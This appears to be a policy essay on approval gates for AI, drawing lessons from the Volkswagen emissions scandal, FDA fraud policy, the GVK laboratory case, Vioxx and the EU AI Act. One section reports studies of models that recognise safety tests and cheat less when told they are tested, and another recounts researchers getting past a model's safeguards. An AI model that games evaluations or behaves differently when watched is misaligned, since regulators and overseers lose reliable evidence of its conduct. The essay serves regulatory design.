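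Researchers at West Virginia University found high emissions from Volkswagen diesels that the official laboratory tests had missed, by driving the cars on ordinary roads with portable instruments. In September 2015 the EPA accused the company of using software to cheat on the tests, and a week later the agency said it would start screening vehicles for such software. The cheating had lasted through several model years because the company could predict the official test conditions exactly.

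### Friendly assessors and false data

Companies often choose and pay their own assessors. The economists Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and Ryan tested the effect of this arrangement in a two-year experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat, published in 2013. Factories there hired private auditors to measure their pollution, and the auditors tended to report levels just below the legal limit when the true levels were higher.

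For a random group of factories, the experimenters assigned the auditors at random, paid them a fixed fee from a central fund and had others repeat some of the measurements. These auditors were 80% less likely to report falsely that a factory complied, and the factories then reduced their pollution. The experiment changed several things at once, so it does not show how much assigning auditors at random would achieve alone.

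Public officials can also be lenient in exchange for money. In the late 1980s, Mylan, an American generic drug maker, suspected that FDA staff were favouring its competitors. It hired private detectives and took their findings to Congress, which began investigating in July 1988. By July 1991, investigators had found that four FDA employees had taken illegal payments and eleven companies had falsified data, according to the FDA's *Fraud, Untrue Statements of Material Facts, Bribery, and Illegal Gratuities* (1991). A generic company mainly has to prove that its copy releases the drug into the body as the original does. Vitarine got its result by testing the original instead of its copy.

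The FDA responded with what became known as its application integrity policy. When a pattern of wrongdoing casts serious doubt on a company's data, the agency normally stops the scientific review of the affected applications until it checks whether the data are reliable. If it finds that fraud has made the data in an application unreliable, it intends to refuse or withdraw approval, even if the company offers correct data as an amendment. The company must submit a new application that identifies the false parts of the original, and its chief executive or another senior official should certify that the new application is true.

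The FDA also expects the company to remove the people involved from any authority over regulated products and to review its other applications with outside consultants. The consultants' reports should go to the agency and the company at the same time, so that managers can't soften them first. Inspectors then return to see whether the company has changed.

Some commenters on the draft policy objected that stopping reviews on suspicion amounted to banning a company without a hearing. The FDA replied in *Fraud, Untrue Statements of Material Facts, Bribery, and Illegal Gratuities; Final Policy* (1991) that a delay is not a refusal. The agency had also found fraudulent material from every company that had paid FDA employees, and in most cases where investigators found problems in one application, they found more in others. Investigators presumably searched hardest at companies they already distrusted,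 so these findings may overstate the pattern, but they justify checking a company's other applications before approving them.

The policy created no new penalties, and the FDA could not ban a dishonest company from applying until Congress gave it that power in 1992. The agency also publishes an *Application Integrity Policy List* of companies whose reviews it has stopped or whose approvals it is withdrawing.

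Fabrication at one laboratory can undermine hundreds of approvals. In May 2014, French inspectors visiting GVK Biosciences, a contract laboratory in Hyderabad, India, found that staff had manipulated heart recordings in studies of generic medicines, apparently for at least five years (Mezher, *EMA Recommends Suspending Drugs over GVK Data Integrity Issues*, 2015). A European Medicines Agency committee then reviewed more than 1,000 products that relied on the laboratory's work (European Medicines Agency, *GVK Biosciences*, 2015). Over 300 had enough evidence from other sources to stay on the market.

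After some companies asked it to reconsider, the committee still recommended suspending about 700 products, according to Applied Clinical Trials. That figure counts each form and strength of a medicine separately. The European agency recommended suspension because the data behind the approvals were no longer reliable, though it had no evidence that any of the products was harmful or ineffective. National authorities could keep a medicine on sale if patients had no adequate alternative, and its maker then had 12 months to supply new data.

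In a similar case at another Indian laboratory, Synapse Labs, the committee recommended suspending almost 400 generic medicines, according to The Pharmaceutical Journal's *EMA committee recommends suspension of almost 400 medicines owing to flawed studies*. Frontier AI has few qualified evaluators, so a careless or dishonest one could do comparable damage. A regulator should record which approvals depend on which evaluator and have a second evaluator repeat the most important tests.

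### How gaming changes the results of a gate

In the earlier example, 100 of the 1,000 systems submitted to the gate were unsafe, and the gate caught 90% of those. Suppose gaming cuts that rate to 50% but doesn't change how the gate treats safe systems.

| Result for 1,000 systems | Without gaming | With gaming |
|---|---|---|
| Unsafe systems approved | 10 | 50 |
| Safe systems approved | 855 | 855 |
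| Total approved | 865 | 905 |
| Unsafe share of those approved | 1.2% | 5.5% |

Unsafe approvals rise fivefold, but total approvals rise by less than 5%. A regulator watching only its approval rate would probably attribute the change to better products. It has to retest some approved systems to find out what happened.

If the regulator retests a random fifth of the 905 systems and detects every unsafe one in that sample, it will find about ten of the 50 unsafe systems and leave about 40 on sale. Random retesting therefore protects the public mainly by deterring companies from gaming the assessments, and how well it deters them depends on the penalty.

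### When the model recognises the test

Volkswagen's software detected emissions tests because engineers designed it to. An AI model can learn to recognise tests without anyone intending it, so a developer may submit misleading results in good faith.

*EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i et al., 2026) tested how well 12 models could distinguish records of tests from records of real use. Given one of each, a model would rate the test as more test-like in roughly 76% to 89% of cases, compared with 50% for guessing. The newest model did best in all three commercial model families studied. In June, *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to ‘game’ safety tests* (Chow, 2026) reported that Chinese models had gone from almost no test recognition to nearly the level of American models within a few months.

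A model's awareness that it is being tested undermines the test only if it changes the model's behaviour, and the evidence on whether it does is mixed. *The Hawthorne Effect in Reasoning Models* (Abdelnabi and Salem, 2025) found that test awareness significantly affected safety behaviour, but differently in different models. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites later research in which models that said they were being tested behaved much as before.

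The newest models may be more sensitive to being told that they are being tested. In a small, explicitly tentative experiment, *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) found that Claude Fable 5.2 cheated on a task in 34% of attempts, but in only 7% when told that the task was part of a test. The previous version, Fable 5.1, cheated in 57% of attempts when not told this and 53% when told.

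A test can also make a model look worse than it is. *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (Hsu and Arnesen, 2026) compared six models in OpenAI's safety tests and in similar real situations, and all six did worse in the tests. Telling a model only that it was being tested made no significant difference. Models behaved substantially better when told correctly what the test was measuring, and substantially worse when told incorrectly. A regulator therefore cannot correct for test recognition by subtracting a fixed amount from every score.

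Developers have started to report evidence that models recognise tests, but not yet in a form that an approval gate could use. Anthropic found signs that recognising a test had shaped a choice by Claude Mythos 5.2 in 43% of its audit records, compared with 32–36% for three earlier models. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports that the company gave little or no estimate of how much this changed the model's behaviour. In at least one case this year, an outside evaluator declined to give an assessment of a model's alignment because the model appeared to recognise the tests.

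A clean result is much weaker evidence when a model recognises tests and behaves better on them. If such a model passes 3,000 tests but recognises 90% of them, only the other 300 are evidence of its ordinary behaviour. Those 300 support an upper limit of about 1 in 100 on its failure rate, whereas 3,000 unrecognised tests would support a limit of about 1 in 1,000. If the model recognises every test, the clean result supports no limit.

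Li and colleagues want developers to report how easily a model can recognise each safety test as a test, alongside the result. A regulator could require this at little cost, and could also compare test results with the model's behaviour during a limited release. If the model often recognises tests, approval should depend more on safeguards that work however the model behaves, such as a separate filter or limits on what the model can access.

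### Checks that make gaming harder

A regulator that receives the raw data doesn't have to trust whoever wrote the summary, because its own staff can repeat the calculation and look for suspicious patterns. If dozens of hiring products report ratios of 0.81 or 0.82 and almost none report 0.78 or 0.79, some companies are probably adjusting their tests to meet the four-fifths threshold, much as the Gujarat auditors reported pollution just under the limit. Raw data protect less well against fabrication, because a careful forger can make false records consistent. They also don't reveal tests that the company left out.

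To deal with unreported tests, a regulator can require the company to register each official test before running it and to send the results automatically to a record the company cannot edit. The company could still rehearse in private, so the regulator should keep some questions secret and replace them often to make practice on old ones less useful.

Inspectors can check the records against the people and machines that supposedly produced them, which is how the French agency discovered the problem at GVK. But the manipulation there had apparently gone on for at least five years before anyone stopped it. Inspectors of AI companies would also need enough technical skill to tell a genuine test record from one written afterwards.

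Unannounced tests are good at catching a company that releases a different product from the one assessed. The regulator can open ordinary customer accounts, run part of the approved test on the service customers use, and compare the scores with the original results. For hiring software, it could send matched applications through an employer's system with the employer's permission. These tests work only after release, so they cannot prevent the first harm. Some differences will have innocent causes, such as a routine update, so a lower score should lead to an inquiry rather than an automatic penalty.

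Outside evaluators can check the release version earlier if the developer gives them access. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) describes three levels of access. At the lowest, evaluators can only send requests to the model and read its answers. At the middle level, they also see some of its internal workings and substantial technical information. At the highest, they can examine all of its internal workings, retrain it for testing and see comprehensive information about how the developer built and tested it.

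Charnock and colleagues think the highest level may suit models whose release depends on the results, as it would under an approval gate. Current practice often falls far short of that. In 2025, the outside evaluators Apollo Research and Britain's AI Security Institute had less than a week to evaluate Claude Sonnet 4.5, which is too little time to design new tests, repeat those with surprising results and fix faulty ones.

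Evaluators with deeper access could leak trade secrets or ways around the safeguards. Charnock and colleagues think developers can probably manage this risk with measures from other industries, such as temporary accounts and secure reading rooms. They would also let evaluators keep access to a model version after the developer has replaced it, so that others can repeat the tests. The regulator should record a digital fingerprint of the approved model's files and check it against the version on the developer's servers. The regulator must also check the filters and instructions around the model, which can change its behaviour without changing those files.

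Following the Gujarat experiment, the regulator should assign assessors at random, pay them from a common fund and have someone else repeat a sample of their work. It should also assign its own reviewers at random, so that a company can't know in advance whom to bribe. Random assignment offers less protection for frontier models because few evaluators are capable of assessing them, and an evaluator may go easy on a lab where she hopes to work next. Barring evaluators from joining a company for a year or two after they assess it would help, but it would also make them harder to recruit.

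Employees can reveal what tests and inspections miss. Large frauds usually involve several people, and the European Medicines Agency distrusted all of GVK's Hyderabad data partly because of the number of staff taking part. California's SB 53 has specific protections for employees of frontier developers who report serious dangers, but they cover only those responsible for assessing or managing the risk of critical safety incidents. An engineer elsewhere in the company who notices a swapped test version may be less sure that she is protected.

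Protection against dismissal may also not be enough to persuade someone to risk her career. The US Securities and Exchange Commission pays whistleblowers 10% to 30% of what it collects when penalties exceed $1 million. Thirty percent of SB 53's maximum fine would be $300,000, less than many engineers at frontier labs earn in a year. Rewards also attract weak or malicious reports, so the regulator needs staff to investigate them before acting.

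Cancelling an approval is the most fitting response to fraud because it takes away what the company cheated to get. The FDA is right to insist on a new application, because a company that could simply replace false data with true data would lose little by trying the false data first. But cancellation also hurts customers, and a regulator may hesitate if thousands of them depend on the product. The GVK decision is a reasonable model for AI, with suspension as the rule and a 12-month exception for uses with no adequate substitute. Products that could cause mass casualties should get no exception.

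### How large a penalty has to be

A company that cares only about money will cheat if it expects to gain more than it expects to pay. If the chance of getting caught is *p*, the gain is *G* and the penalty is *F*, the penalty deters cheating only when *p* × *F* is greater than *G*. With a 20% chance of detection, the penalty must be more than five times the gain. If the regulator also takes back the gain whenever it catches a company, the additional penalty must be more than four times the gain.

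California's SB 53 forbids frontier developers to make materially false statements about catastrophic risk, with a maximum fine of $1 million per violation. If a violation had a 20% chance of being detected, the expected fine would be at most $200,000. If a misleading report let a developer launch a month early and earn an extra $100 million, the fine would have to exceed $500 million to deter it at that detection rate. A $1 million fine would not deter it even if detection were certain.

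This is less of a defect in SB 53 than it seems, because a developer with bad results can publish them and launch anyway, so it has less to gain by lying. If California turned the report into an approval gate and kept the same fines, false reports would become a danger because developers would have much more to gain from them.

The EU's maximum fine for general-purpose models, 3% of worldwide turnover, is a more serious threat. A developer with €10 billion in turnover could be fined up to €300 million, which would deter cheating worth up to €60 million if the chance of detection were 20%.

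Volkswagen agreed to pay $2.8 billion in criminal penalties and $1.5 billion in civil penalties. That is about $7,300 for each affected vehicle in the United States, excluding the billions more it committed to settlements over the cars. If the company had put the chance of paying these penalties at 20%, its expected cost from them would have been about $1,460 per vehicle. Even a very large fine can therefore look affordable to managers who doubt they will be caught.

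Raising the chance of detection is often better than raising the fine. If the chance of detection is 50%, the penalty needs to be only a little over twice the gain. A small company cannot pay more than it owns, so once the fine exceeds that amount, only better detection, loss of the approval or penalties for individual managers will add any deterrence. The FDA's requirement that a senior official personally certify the new application is useful because that official will find it harder to blame a junior employee later.

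Heavy penalties should apply only to deliberate or reckless deception. A company that faced a €300 million fine for an honest mistake in its bias test would have good reason to hide the mistake. The FDA may let a company correct an inadvertent error without a new application, although it can still check the rest of the company's data if careless errors form a pattern. An AI law should go further and require a company that promptly reports its own error to repeat the test, but exempt it from any fine.

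## Review time and assessments that go out of date

Even an honest, complete assessment describes a product only as it was when it was tested. An approval of the ranking software could go out of date if the company retrained the software on newer applications, if employers started using it to choose whom to dismiss, or if a customer connected it to a tool that rejects applicants before any manager sees the list. The approval could also go out of date with no change to the software, if a researcher discovered that it marks down people with career breaks.

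A rule that requires a new assessment only when the product changes will miss the last of these. Regulators of dams, pesticides and drugs have dealt with this problem for decades.

### New information about a half-built dam

American environmental law takes its rule on outdated assessments from the U.S. Supreme Court's *Marsh v. Oregon Natural Resources Council* (1989). The Army Corps of Engineers was building a dam on Elk Creek in Oregon, upstream of some of the country's best fishing. Its impact statement dated from 1971, and a 1980 supplement predicted no major effect on fish production. Four local groups sued in 1985 to require a second supplement before construction continued. They relied on a memo in which two state biologists warned that the dam would harm fishing, and on a soil survey that suggested the water might be muddier.

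The Court unanimously sided with the Corps on this point. If an agency had to reopen its statement for every new fact, it would be "always awaiting updated information only to find the new information outdated". An agency must write a supplement only if major federal action remains to be taken and the new information shows that this action will have significant effects the agency has not considered. The Corps had hired two independent experts, who found serious faults in the study behind the memo. Judges should defer to that kind of technical conclusion once they have checked that the agency reached it through reasoned analysis.

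The Court's test is a sensible way to decide which new information matters. Learning that the ranking software's ratio is 0.84 instead of 0.85 would not justify a new assessment, but the discovery about career breaks would.

The test also has a gap that would be serious for AI, because the duty to supplement lasts only while the agency still has something to do. In 2004 the Supreme Court held that an agency did not have to supplement its statement for a land-use plan, because approving the plan had completed the action. Releasing a model could likewise count as completing the action. A law copied from *Marsh* could therefore stop applying on launch day, just as most of the new information starts to arrive. An AI statute should treat each further month of sale as part of the action, so that the duty continues after launch.

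The Corps also didn't receive the biologists' memo until after the groups had sued. Developers should have to send the regulator any finding that contradicts their assessment, so that the regulator doesn't have to rely on a lawsuit to learn about it.

### Pesticides with a renewal date

A renewal date triggers a new review even if nobody has reported a problem. US law requires the EPA to review every registered pesticide at least every 15 years. In the EU, the first approval of a pesticide's active substance normally lasts no more than ten years, and the maker must then apply again with up-to-date evidence.

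American and European regulators have fallen behind on pesticide reviews. The EPA was supposed to finish its first round of more than 700 reviews by October 2022, and Congress gave it four more years. An American registration continues until the EPA acts, so the maker can keep selling the product when a review is late. A European approval expires, but the European Commission extends it if the delay is not the maker's fault. The approval of the weedkiller glyphosate was due to end in 2012, and the EU extended it several times before renewing it in 2017.

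These periods are far too long for AI. An annual renewal could suit the ranking software, because the mix of applicants and jobs changes fairly slowly. If a developer replaces a frontier model within months, even an annual renewal would come after the model's busiest period. It would still be useful for older models that keep running in other companies' products.

### How Vioxx stayed on sale

Vioxx, a painkiller made by Merck, did not change between its approval in 1999 and its withdrawal in 2004. In 2000, Merck reported a trial of about 8,000 arthritis patients, designed to show that Vioxx was gentler on the stomach than naproxen, an older drug. It was gentler, but the patients who took it had several times as many heart attacks as those who took naproxen. Merck suggested that the difference arose because naproxen protected the heart. The trial had no placebo group, so it could not show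 whether Merck was right.

The FDA could not order Merck to change the label, and the two negotiated until April 2002 before the label included the heart risk. A later trial of about 2,600 people found that heart attacks, strokes and similar events were roughly twice as common with Vioxx as with a placebo. Merck withdrew the drug in September 2004. David Graham, an FDA scientist, and his colleagues later estimated that Vioxx had caused between 88,000 and 140,000 extra cases of serious heart disease in the United States. That estimate depends on how far the trial results apply to ordinary patients, but the harm would be severe even if the true number were much lower.

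In 2007 Congress gave the FDA the power to order safety changes to a label and to require new studies after approval. A company can also strengthen a warning without waiting for the agency's permission. Similar powers would be useful for AI. A regulator could order the maker of the ranking software to study career breaks, and the maker could stop offering the software for certain jobs without first filing an application.

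The evidence that finally settled the question came from a Merck trial of whether Vioxx prevented growths in the bowel. An approval system should not rely on that kind of luck. If an early result is worrying but ambiguous, the regulator should order a study to resolve it and set a deadline.

### Which updates need a new approval

Software changes far more often than drugs do, so a law has to distinguish routine updates from new products. The EU AI Act does this by defining a "substantial modification" as a change after sale that the provider did not plan for in its first conformity assessment, and that either affects compliance with the Act or alters the system's intended purpose. Such a change to a high-risk system requires a new conformity assessment. A customer who makes the change takes on the provider's duties.

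Quarterly retraining of the ranking software would not count as a substantial modification if the company had described it in the original file and the software still met the requirements. Selling the same software to choose whom to dismiss would count, because the purpose is different. The provider normally makes this judgement itself, as it does when deciding whether its system is high-risk. The discovery about career breaks would not be a modification, so it would fall under the Act's separate duties to monitor products and correct faults. Certificates from notified bodies expire after four or five years, but a provider that assesses itself has no renewal date.

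The FDA has a more precise method for medical devices. Since December 2022, a maker has been able to submit a change plan with its application. Once the FDA approves the plan together with the device, the maker can carry out the planned changes without returning for permission. The FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025) calls for a description of the changes, the methods for developing and testing them, and an assessment of their risks and benefits.

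One of the FDA's hypothetical examples is software that monitors intensive-care patients and sounds an alarm when their condition becomes unstable. The maker plans to retrain it to give fewer false alarms without missing many more emergencies. The FDA leaves the figures blank, so suppose the approved version detects 90% of emergencies and the plan allows that rate to fall by at most two percentage points.

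| | Allowed update | Update that needs a new application |
|---|---|---|
| What the retrained version does | Gives significantly fewer false alarms and still detects 89.5% of emergencies | Detects emergencies as well as before, and can also predict them in advance |
| Does the plan cover it? | Yes, if the test shows with confidence that detection is above 88% | No, because the plan has no method for testing predictions |
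| What the maker must do | Record the change, update the label and tell users | Apply to the FDA before selling it with the new claim |

The second update may well be an improvement, but a false prediction could lead a doctor to treat a patient who was fine, and nobody has tested how often that happens. The FDA also requires a new application if a maker carries out a planned change differently from how the plan describes, for example by using a different standard to decide which answers are correct.

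This method would work well for the ranking software. The plan could permit retraining every quarter for the same kinds of job if the whole confidence interval for the ratio stays above 0.80. The method would work less well for frontier models, because a developer can plan only for changes it foresees, and the most worrying changes are often abilities that nobody predicted.

### The bypass reported days after Fable 5's release

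Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on 9 June 2026. Within three days, the government had learned that researchers at Amazon could get past the model's safeguards, and the Commerce Department had imposed its export controls. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the researchers had prompted the model to identify several software vulnerabilities, and in one case it wrote code showing how to exploit the flaw.

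Anthropic considers the bypass minor. It says every other model it tested, including its own much weaker Haiku 4.5, could produce the same demonstration. Anthropic has an obvious interest in that conclusion, though it also says CAISI's researchers tested the safeguards and agreed that they were extremely strong. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* reports that CAISI seems to have tested the model only days before it went offline. So government experts had apparently examined the model, and outsiders still found a bypass that led to its removal from the market.

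A longer review might have found this bypass, but no review can match the amount of testing a model gets after launch. Ten testers working full time for four weeks put in 1,600 hours. If a million customers each spend five minutes on unusual requests, they put in about 83,000 hours. An expert finds far more in an hour than a curious customer does. The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026) reports that Britain's AI Security Institute needed only about six hours to get hacking tips out of OpenAI's newest chatbot. But some of the people who try a model after its release are experts too.

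Anthropic says it is probably impossible to make any model fully resistant to such bypasses. If so, an approval that assumes nobody will find one is out of date almost from the start. The regulator should instead assume that people will find some, and state in the approval how serious a bypass must be to reopen the case.

### How many reviews run at once

The number of models under review at any time equals the number arriving each month multiplied by the length of a review in months. Frazier and Rozenshtein cite a recent three-month period with six model releases, or two a month. At that rate, two models would be under review at any time if each review took 30 days, and six if each took 90.

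A longer review does not by itself mean a more thorough one. Suppose the regulator has 30 evaluators who do nothing else.

| Length of review | Models under review at once | Evaluators for each model | Work on each model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 days | 2 | 15 | 15 person-months |
| 90 days | 6 | 5 | 15 person-months |

If a legislature triples the review period from 30 to 90 days without hiring more staff, reviewers still do the same amount of work on each model. The extra 60 days help only with tasks that need time to pass, such as waiting for a developer to fix a flaw and then testing the fix, so the change mostly delays releases.

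These averages also assume that models arrive at even intervals, but rival developers often release theirs within days of one another. If four models arrive in the same month, each gets half as many evaluators, or some have to wait. To avoid this, a regulator needs more staff than it can use in quiet months, which is hard to defend in a budget hearing.

Updates add to the evaluators' work. Two new models a month is 24 a year. If each has six updates a year that need a partial re-test, and each re-test takes one person-month, re-testing occupies 12 of the 30 evaluators. That leaves nine person-months for each new model instead of 15.

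### Who could do the work in 2026

The figure of 30 evaluators is probably too high for the United States. Transformer reported in July that Britain's AI Security Institute had more than three times CAISI's staff and almost six times its funding. The institute says it has over 100 technical staff, and The Star put its total staff at roughly 100, so CAISI probably has about 30 people for all its work.

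CAISI's funding is equally limited. *NIST Budget Update* (Gates and Szakal, 2026) gives its current budget as $11 million and the administration's request for the next financial year as $28 million. The think tank IFP put CAISI's funding at about $15 million, including part of a loan from a federal technology fund. If CAISI spent all $15 million on reviewing 24 models a year, it would have $625,000 for each, while the FDA collects more than $4 million in fees for a single new drug application. CAISI's current tasks do not include running a compulsory approval gate, yet IFP estimated that it needs $26 million a year for a basic version of them and $84 million to do them all.

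The White House science adviser, Michael Kratsios, told Congress that CAISI "can certainly benefit from more resources", according to FedScoop (2026). But the administration has also weakened the centre. In June it stopped CAISI from publishing its model assessments, Transformer reports. By October it had renamed the centre the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence and was planning to move three of its senior officials to the White House, according to Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026). ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026) reported in November that the centre had no permanent leader. PBS News' *AP sources* (2026) adds that its officials were reporting informally to a White House office, which has raised concerns about their independence.

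Britain is better prepared, with staff and money for several serious evaluations at once, but its institute has no power to refuse a release. The institute also warns that low-budget tests can understate the danger, because a model may fail at a hacking task with a small computing budget and succeed with a larger one. MLex's *AI cyber risks may be understated by lower-budget tests, UK institute warns* (2026) quotes its conclusion that "the most informative evaluations may be expensive". A regulator with too little money would therefore be slow and would also approve models it should refuse.

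The EU's notified bodies have no common budget or headcount because they are separate organisations funded by fees from the companies they assess. Most of their AI work will concern regulated products, and their record with medical devices suggests they could fall behind. After the EU tightened its device rules in 2017, the notified bodies, which now number about 50, could not certify products fast enough. In 2023 the EU postponed the 2024 deadlines to 2027 or 2028 so that hospitals would not lose access to devices. When an approval gate lacks staff, governments tend to let products through without the new checks, because voters would notice a shortage.

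### Five ways to keep an approval current

| Method | What it catches | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Expiry date | Slow changes that nobody reports | Anything that happens before the date |
| Trigger based on capability or use | A large gain in ability, or a new kind of customer | Abilities nobody measures, and new knowledge about an unchanged model |
| Re-test of changed parts only | Faults in routine updates | Faults caused by the way old and new parts work together |
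| Staged release | Failures that show up in early use | Rare or slow harm, and attackers who wait for the full launch |
| Power to suspend | Serious harm discovered late | Harm already done, and copies the developer cannot recall |

Partial re-tests save the most work, but they are risky when the parts of a system depend on one another. For example, a filter might block dangerous answers in English but not in a rare language, which does no harm while the model can barely use that language. If the developer then improves the model's language skills, an evaluator who tests only those skills will find better translations but miss the dangerous answers that can now get past the filter. Every re-test should therefore include a short set of safety tests on the whole product.

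Triggers for reassessment need to cover changes in use as well as capability. A chatbot that moves from writing emails to running a company's payments may be the same model with the same test scores, but its mistakes now do more harm. A regulator could reopen an assessment when a developer connects a model to a new class of tools, or when the number of users passes a level stated in the approval.

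### Large changes made in small steps

Easier approval for small updates gives developers a reason to divide a large change into small ones. Suppose a model needs a new review only if it scores more than 10% higher on a hacking test than the previous version. A developer could release eight updates without review, each raising the score by 9%, and the last version would score almost twice as high as the one the regulator approved (1.09⁸ ≈ 1.99). This could also happen unintentionally, because frequent small updates are good engineering practice.

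The remedy is to compare each update with the last fully reviewed version. Under that rule, the second update would already be about 19% above the approved version and would need a new review. In the FDA's intensive-care example, the permitted loss of two points is measured from the original device, however many updates follow. A maker that claims a later product is equivalent to an approved device must compare the product with the version of that device that existed before any planned changes. Makers must also describe the combined effect of all the changes in a plan, because changes that are harmless individually can be harmful together.

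A fixed baseline works only for what the regulator measures. A developer could keep the hacking score constant while gradually giving the model a longer memory, access to email and permission to spend money. The regulator could keep a running list of such changes and require a full review after a set number, even if each one looks trivial.

### Releasing a model in stages

*US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026) also reported that the government asked OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6 to vetted partners, which amounted to an improvised staged release. OpenAI complied but did not want such vetting to become the normal way to launch a model, according to RANE's *From Laissez-Faire to Licensing* (2026). It had reason to object to a stage with no published end. A stage with a fixed length and a stated test for moving on would be much easier to defend.

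The rule of three gives a rough guide to how fast the stages can grow. If a model completes 10,000 uses without a serious failure, its failure rate is probably no more than 3 in 10,000. A second stage of 100,000 uses should then produce at most about 30 failures. The same limit applies to any stage ten times as large as the one before, and a stage three times as large should produce at most about nine. The regulator can choose the growth rate based on how many failures the public could tolerate. If even one failure would be a catastrophe, staged release is as unsuitable as conditional approval.

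The calculation depends on early users resembling later ones and on somebody noticing the failures. Vetted partners are the users least likely to attempt an attack. A regulator should therefore pay skilled testers to attack the product during each stage and include some ordinary customers before the full launch.

### Suspending an approval

Of the five methods, only a power to suspend can stop an unforeseen danger on the day someone discovers it. It is also the easiest to misuse, so it needs a published scale of severity. After the June controls, Anthropic proposed scoring each bypass on four points: how much it adds to what attackers can already do, how many kinds of attack it enables, how little effort it takes to use, and how easily other people can find it. Anthropic is developing the scale with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. According to Anthropic, the Fable 5 bypass would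 score low on at least the first point, because weaker models could do the same things.

A regulator could adopt these four points, but it should not let the developer do the scoring. A company that decides how serious its own flaws are has the same conflict of interest as one that decides whether its own update is substantial.

A suspension can also end in stages. The government let a group of American organisations return to Mythos 5 on 26 June, four days before it lifted the controls on both models. Bove (2026), in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, called the result a "fragile truce" between the company and the administration. If the conditions for restoring access were written down, customers' access would not depend on the state of that relationship.

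The repair is itself an update. Anthropic trained a new filter that blocks the reported technique more than 99% of the time, but the filter also interrupts harmless coding requests more often. If a fix like this had to wait 30 days for review, users would be exposed to a known flaw in the meantime. Developers should be able to install safety fixes at once and report them within a few days, much as a drug company can strengthen a warning before the FDA has approved the new wording. The regulator should then test the repaired product as a whole, partly to check that the developer has not labeled other changes as safety fixes.
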